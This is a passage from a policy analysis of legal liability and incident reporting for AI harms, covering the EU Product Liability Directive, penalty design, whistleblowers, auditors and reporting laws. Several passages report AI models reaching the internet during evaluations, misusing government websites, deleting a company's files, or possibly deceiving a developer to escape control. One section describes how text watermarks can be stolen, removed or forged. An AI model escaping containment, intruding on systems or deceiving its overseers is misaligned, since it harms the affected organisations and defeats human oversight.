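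Even after identifying the model, a court must divide responsibility among the people and companies involved. A company might build a medical chatbot on another company's model, and a user might ignore the chatbot's warning to see a doctor. Dividing responsibility is harder when the companies are in different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds such a chatbot on a model published by an American developer. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but the developer's is unsettled.

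An AI system can't own money or be a defendant, so any blame jurors would give it must go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, and each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted a company's files. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, the user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

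Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed the system in 25% of all valid judgments, ranging from 9.5% for the weight-loss plan to 39.6% for the leaked manuscript. When they could no longer blame the system, participants moved some of its share of the blame to the user, the victim or both in 71 of 97 judgments (73%), rather than assigning all of it to the company behind the system.

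Three participants who started from the same division of fault in the manuscript case show how much this can matter. The last two columns apply their answers to a $100,000 loss when the user has no money.

| | Victim / company / user | Company pays only its own share | Company is jointly and severally liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with 15% for the AI system | 10% / 40% / 35% | – | – |
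| First participant | 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Second participant | 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Third participant | 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The 73% figure assumes that the company should take all of the system's blame, as an employer does for an employee. The second participant instead scaled up everyone's share in proportion, which is also reasonable. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only judgments that blamed the company more than proportional scaling would, the figure fell to 26 of 95, or 27%. In two of the four cases, they had also written the story so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

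They propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. As the table shows, this would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. The rule is harsh in extreme cases. If a rich company is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss, a poor user 98% and the victim 1%, the company can owe $99,000.

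Jurors who learned about the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the last part of the experiment, some participants learned of a rule under which a small change in fault would greatly change the payment. Only 10 of their 258 judgments (3.9%) crossed the threshold where the payment changed, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had not heard about such a rule. Those who crossed it usually gave a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the money. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect for any single rule, and real jurors hear evidence for days and decide together.

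Legislators have started to choose between these approaches. A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers by their relative responsibility when an automated decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination law. The European Union has chosen joint and several liability for defective products, including AI systems.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and settles an old dispute by defining software as a product. According to the preamble in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a version from shortly before publication, this includes AI systems that people use over the internet. The directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service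 after December 8, 2026. (The original date was December 9, which the EU corrected in May 2026.)

Liability under the Directive is strict, but a victim must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Several rules make this easier:

- If a victim presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents and explain them clearly.
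- The court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

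The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one could matter a great deal for AI because courts in many European countries normally require a high degree of probability. But that presumption is probably still all-or-nothing, like the ordinary rule.

The Directive also helps victims find somebody to sue. If they can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable if it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month. If the developer is based outside the EU, an importer or official representative can be liable. A company that builds a defective model into its product is liable together with the model's developer.

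Developers can still avoid liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could be important for AI models, whose behaviour often surprises their makers. But the directive's preamble holds a manufacturer responsible for a product designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to reconcile this with the defence. National governments can also exclude the defence, and Finland plans to keep its existing exclusion, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith.

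The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the company has. Under the preamble, a product is presumed defective if it lacks legally required logging. But a developer with no legal duty to keep logs could delete them after a month and have nothing to disclose.

### Harms and countries the Directive misses

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data they don't use professionally. The preamble rules out claims based only on lost money, invaded privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, an American bank that leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the Directive, a business that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses them money.

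These limits exclude most of the hidden harms discussed earlier. The borrowers whom an AI tool overcharged by $20 lost only money, as did the father who paid a fraudster after hearing a cloned voice. Patients whose records were stolen suffered an invasion of privacy. Hugging Face is excluded because it is a company. The Directive would cover a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot, but such harms already reach court most easily. Even then, a developer may argue that the chatbot supplied information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held, under the old law, that a dangerous health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product.

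The new rules are therefore likely to add little deterrence for harms that few people notice. Suppose they raised the success rate at the last of the four steps in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.8. The developer's chance of paying would rise from 0.05 to 0.08, still far below the 0.4 at which it would buy monitoring. The Directive provides only compensation, so a court can't use it to multiply damages to make up for harms that never come to light.

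It also depends on national laws, because EU countries have to write a directive into their own legislation. With less than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on October 27, 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

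A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of the excluded harms. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume that a company's carelessness caused what its system did. Businesses could have used it too, as could victims of discrimination where national law allowed such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

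The intrusions of 2026 revived the debate over AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development as well as finished products. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the same gap in an exchange with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member. The centre-right's argument is weak on this point, because the AI Act lets regulators fine a company but gives victims no right to damages.

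### Logs, watermarks and fingerprints

Better technical evidence could make many of these legal rules unnecessary. The best evidence is usually the developer's log, but the developer may delete it before the harm occurs. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a thief might exploit a flaw four years after an AI assistant wrote it. European privacy law also discourages companies from keeping people's conversations longer than necessary.

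A *watermark* puts the evidence in the output itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a method that uses a secret key to sort the possible next words into a new green list and red list at every step. The model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If each list holds half the words, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones. The chance of finding 140 in such a text is less than one in 100 million.

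Short texts provide much weaker evidence. In a text of twenty words, at least the same proportion of green ones (14) would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Computer code is also hard to watermark, because often only one next symbol is correct. People can weaken a watermark by rewording the text, and can also forge one. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, spent less than $50 on queries to a watermarked model and could then imitate or remove its watermark more than 80% of the time. A fraudster could use this method to frame a developer.

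The AI Act also requires developers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. The mark has to show that AI made the content, but it doesn't have to show whose AI it was. It could therefore help a victim prove that an AI system was involved without revealing whom to sue.

Investigators can also try to identify a model by its writing style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97% of the time. An investigator would have to consider many more models. Suppose a test recognises 97% of one model's texts and wrongly matches 3% of other models' texts. If that model writes 1% of all AI text, a match is correct only about a quarter of the time, which would not satisfy the more-likely-than-not rule.

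All these methods work worst with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer logging their use. Users can switch off a watermark that separate software adds; in an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they could do this by deleting one line of code. Researchers can build a watermark into the model itself, but further training may erase it and can also change the model's style. Even a correct match may identify only the original developer, not the person who removed the model's safeguards. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but it covers companies that build such software into their products, so their customers can still sue them.

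The rules of proof also affect which developers will pay for better tracing. Under market-share liability, developer A pays $50 million a year for $20 million of harm. It would save $30 million a year if a reliable watermark let it prove which flaws were its own, so it has a strong reason to develop one. C would pay $40 million more if its flaws could be traced, so it has a reason to avoid watermarking. But if A and B marked all their code, a court could infer that any unmarked flaw came from C. That inference fails once an open-weight assistant is in wide use, because unmarked code could have come from anyone with a copy.

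## Getting harms found and reported

Easier rules of proof help only victims who already suspect an AI system. The developer often has the best evidence about a harm, so whether harms come to light depends heavily on whether the developer looks for them and reports them. In the earlier example, one harm in ten is traced to a developer, and half of those cases end in payment. If the developer reports a harm, its chance of paying rises from 0.05 to 0.5. At that level, the $2 million monitoring system is worth buying even if courts award only compensatory damages. But reporting a $100 million harm also raises the developer's expected payment from $5 million to $50 million, so staying silent saves it an expected $45 million.

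### Why large penalties encourage hiding

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that making a company pay for its employees' crimes can increase the number of crimes. Monitoring staff deters some offences, but it also produces evidence of the rest, which the company then has to pay for. If the extra liability outweighs the savings from deterrence, the company does better by monitoring less.

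A developer that searches its logs faces the same problem. Suppose the search prevents no harm by itself but doubles p from 0.05 to 0.10, because investigators can obtain the results. With a 10% yearly chance of a $100 million harm, the search raises the compensation the developer can expect to pay from $500,000 to $1 million a year. If courts multiply damages by twenty, the expected payment rises from $10 million to $20 million instead, which makes the developer's reason not to search twenty times as strong.

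A company may also spend money on hiding the harm it causes. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) added this possibility to Becker's model and found that the best fine can be lower than the most an offender could pay, because larger fines lead offenders to spend more on avoiding detection. If deleting logs would halve p to 0.025, a developer would pay up to $5 million a year to delete them if it faced multiplied damages, but only up to $250,000 if it faced compensatory damages alone.

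A developer that looks for harms may have to interrupt its work, even if it isn't fined. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet.

### A lower penalty for companies that look and tell

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, propose a high penalty that falls sharply for a company that monitors itself, reports what it finds and helps put it right. Each step should earn its own reduction, because otherwise a developer that had neglected monitoring would gain nothing by reporting a harm it discovered by accident. A company that takes all three steps should still pay something, so that it has a reason to limit risky activities.

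The size of the reduction for reporting comes from a model in Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Let D be the penalty for a developer that stays silent and gets caught, and R the charge for one that reports. Staying silent costs p·D on average, so the right charge is

R = p·D = 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million.

Under the 1/p rule, D is H/p, so R is H. A developer that reports a harm pays for the harm it caused, and one that hides it pays twenty times as much if anyone finds out. When the developer decides how much care to take, it expects to pay $100 million for each harm whether it plans to report or not, so the discount for reporting doesn't weaken deterrence.

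If the charge for reporting is exactly $100 million, a developer that cares only about average costs has no reason to prefer reporting to staying silent. Lowering the charge to $99 million saves it $1 million on average if it reports, and weakens deterrence by only 1%. A risk-averse developer might report even at $100 million, because it would rather pay a known sum than face a 5% chance of losing $2 billion. Kaplow and Shavell list this reduction in risk as one of two advantages of self-reporting, along with saving the authorities the cost of detecting anyone who reports.

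The discount usually has to be larger than $1 million, because reporting has other costs. Suppose a developer would lose $20 million in business if a harm became known, and would have to spend $500,000 a year searching its logs. If one harm occurs every ten years, the search costs $5 million per harm. The charge for a reported harm must then be below $75 million. With a charge just below that, the developer still loses almost $95 million per harm from the charge and lost business, plus the cost of the search, so it has nearly the full incentive to prevent one.

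The threat to silent developers also has to remain credible. If the state dismissed most of its investigators because companies were reporting, p might fall to 0.01. Staying silent would then cost $20 million on average, and no developer would pay $75 million to report. The same problem arises if the developer can't afford the penalty. A developer with $500 million in assets expects to lose only $25 million by staying silent, so it won't report unless the charge and the other costs of reporting total less than that.

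### Paying employees to come forward

Whistleblowers can make it riskier for a company to stay silent about harms, even without the company's help. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million.

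Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can claim rewards because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in industries without such rewards. The comparison is not an experiment, and healthcare fraud may be easier for staff to notice, but the difference is large. Rewards matter partly because employees risk their jobs by reporting fraud. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities.

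Rewards may also prevent fraud. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies that first faced paid whistleblowing under the SEC's programme with companies that already faced it under state laws. It estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. If staff who work on the most serious risks report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, developers may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the fine would add little at the current level of fines. Even 30% of a $1 million fine is only $300,000, and an engineer at a leading developer may own shares worth many times that. If penalties were as large as the 1/p rule requires,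 a 1% reward would be $20 million.

Whistleblowers can reveal only what someone inside the company knows. But they are well placed to expose a decision to ignore an alert or delete a log, which outsiders would struggle to prove.

### The EPA's discount for disclosure

Since 1995 the EPA has offered a discount much like the one Arlen and Kraakman describe. If a company finds a violation through regular self-checks, reports it within 21 days and promptly fixes it, the agency waives the part of the fine meant as punishment. If the company found the violation by accident, the agency waives 75% of that part. In both cases the EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

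*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. They were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for what they revealed. Both results fit the theory that lower penalties for self-reporting and the threat of enforcement together encourage disclosure.

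In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short compared facilities that had disclosed violations with similar facilities that had not. The disclosers later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. The EPA's programme is voluntary, so some companies may have already decided to improve before they disclosed. The study is therefore better evidence that disclosure identifies trustworthy companies than that the penalty discount made them trustworthy.

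Companies also seem to report mainly minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that disclosures under the EPA's policy mostly concerned lapses such as poor record-keeping, which were minor compared with the violations the EPA found itself. An AI developer offered a similar discount on penalties might report dozens of trivial incidents but not the one that could bankrupt it.

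### Auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor can find what a company would prefer to hide, unless the auditor depends on that company for work. Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. Half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

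- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many reported readings fell just below it. Audits usually cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. At plants with the new arrangement, false reports of compliance were 80% less common. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using more honest auditors.

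Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. Extra inspections in the same state had earlier achieved little. The audit reform changed what the regulator could believe about every plant in the programme, including those it never visited. But Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

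AI developers are about to adopt something closer to Gujarat's old system, because each company will hire its own auditor. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The deadline is part of a voluntary agreement with the White House, and there is no penalty for missing it (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

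A regulator could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. This would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where auditors could compare each reading with a legal limit and many firms could do the work. Few people outside the leading developers can judge whether a model is safely contained, and some of them hope to work for a developer.

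Congress is considering other arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on developers for business, but they would still need enough access and expertise to find important problems.

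### What AI developers have to report

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence about AI risks by having developers disclose how they manage those risks and government bodies check the disclosures. New York and Illinois have followed with laws that also cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

| Rule | Main duty to report or submit to checks | Position in December 2026 |
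|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Takes effect in 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models without undue delay | In force |
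| White House order of October 2026 | Disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage | No stated penalty |

A short reporting deadline helps little if the law doesn't cover the incident. California officials said the intrusion at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only in limited circumstances. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required a report in that case but may not require one for future incidents.

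The White House issued its order on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told all AI companies that disclosure was "not optional" and said it expected Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

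Days later, the task force asked a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

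The task force has since turned to incentives. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page, says that in November it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. There is no clear penalty for staying silent. The offer may persuade a developer that wants to report but fears a fine, but it does nothing for one that expects no penalty for silence. Promises from federal agencies also don't protect developers from lawsuits by victims.

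### What silence costs

American fines for failing to report are far too small to change a developer's choice when a great deal of money is at stake. Suppose the law requires a report of the $100 million harm, which SB 53 might not do for a harm of that size. Silence saves the developer $45 million in expected compensation. If the state discovers one concealed harm in twenty, the fine for concealment must exceed

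$45 million/0.05 = $900 million.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. If auditors could expose half of all concealed harms, a fine of just over $90 million would be enough to deter developers. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would allow a fine that size against a large developer.

A state can also encourage developers to report harms by keeping the reports confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. If victims never learn of a report, the developer risks little by filing it. A state can still use the report to warn other companies or demand repairs, but the people who could claim damages don't find out about the harm. A better compromise would be to require the developer to tell identifiable victims directly, as breach-notification laws do, and reduce its fine in return.

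Developers sometimes report harms without being forced to. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip before anyone there had connected it with an AI system. A developer may want to keep the trust of governments and customers, or may expect a leak to hurt it more than an admission would. These motives are probably strongest when the harm is small. Nobody has yet seen what a leading developer would do if it discovered that it had caused $1 billion in damage and no one else knew.

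### Harms the developer does not know about

The reporting deadlines in California and New York start only once the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never searches for incidents has nothing to report. A legislature could close this gap by requiring regular searches and punishing developers that fail to do them, whether or not anyone was harmed.

Checking a random sample of logs would find few rare incidents. If ten of the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched had shown an intrusion, an auditor who read a random million would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any. Automated searches of all the logs and searches aimed at the riskiest activities are more promising. Anthropic's first, much narrower search found three of the four intrusions.

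Other companies can also learn from a good report where to look for similar problems. All four intrusions happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Any other developer that had hired that partner would have had good reason to check its own tests as soon as it heard about the first intrusion.

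Many harms never appear in a developer's logs. A coding assistant's logs might contain the faulty lines it wrote for a hospital, but not the theft they made possible four years later. A regulator could let victims of such delayed harms submit the faulty code and require developers to search their logs for it, if they have kept them long enough. To find small harms spread across many people, the regulator could test the product from outside. For example, it could send a loan-pricing tool thousands of invented applications and compare its offers with those of a better tool. This could reveal a $20 overcharge that neither the borrowers nor the developer had noticed.

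These methods would do little about a voice cloned with an open-weight model on a private computer, because the developer has no record of it to report or show an auditor.

Close scrutiny can reveal how much usually stays hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the books carefully. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the additional frauds uncovered to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. A regulator could estimate p for AI harms similarly, by exhaustively searching a few randomly chosen products for harms and calculating what share were already public.

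### When lawyers control the investigation

Even after a company finds a harm, fear of lawsuits can stop anyone from learning from it. American law often lets a company keep confidential what it tells its lawyers and what they prepare for a lawsuit, which is one reason lawyers often run the investigation after a cyberattack.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people involved in investigating cybersecurity incidents. They found that lawyers often told technical investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, and limited who inside the company could see the findings. Some lawyers refused to share any written report with insurers or regulators. The lawyers had reason to worry that written reports could be used in lawsuits, because in 2020 a federal court made the bank Capital One give its investigators' report to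 customers who were suing over a data breach.

Schwarcz and Wolff think greater liability for AI companies could have the same result. The larger the damages, the more a damaging sentence in a report would cost the developer.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion shows that a company can publish useful findings despite this risk. But GovAI points out that the recent investigations were voluntary and limited, and that they left important questions unanswered. The EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation either.

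*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways to preserve the lessons from incidents. Governments would require disclosure of severe incidents, and insurers would demand a structured technical report before settling a major claim. For less serious events, the US standards agency NIST would run a voluntary, anonymised database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA's system has collected more than two million reports. Its protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so it complements mandatory investigation of the worst events.

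Aviation also separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who pays. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes and publishes its view of the cause, but plaintiffs can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A similar body for AI could publish an honest account of an incident without giving victims conclusions to use in court. Victims would still need access to the logs and other underlying facts, because hiding those too would make the developer less likely to pay damages.
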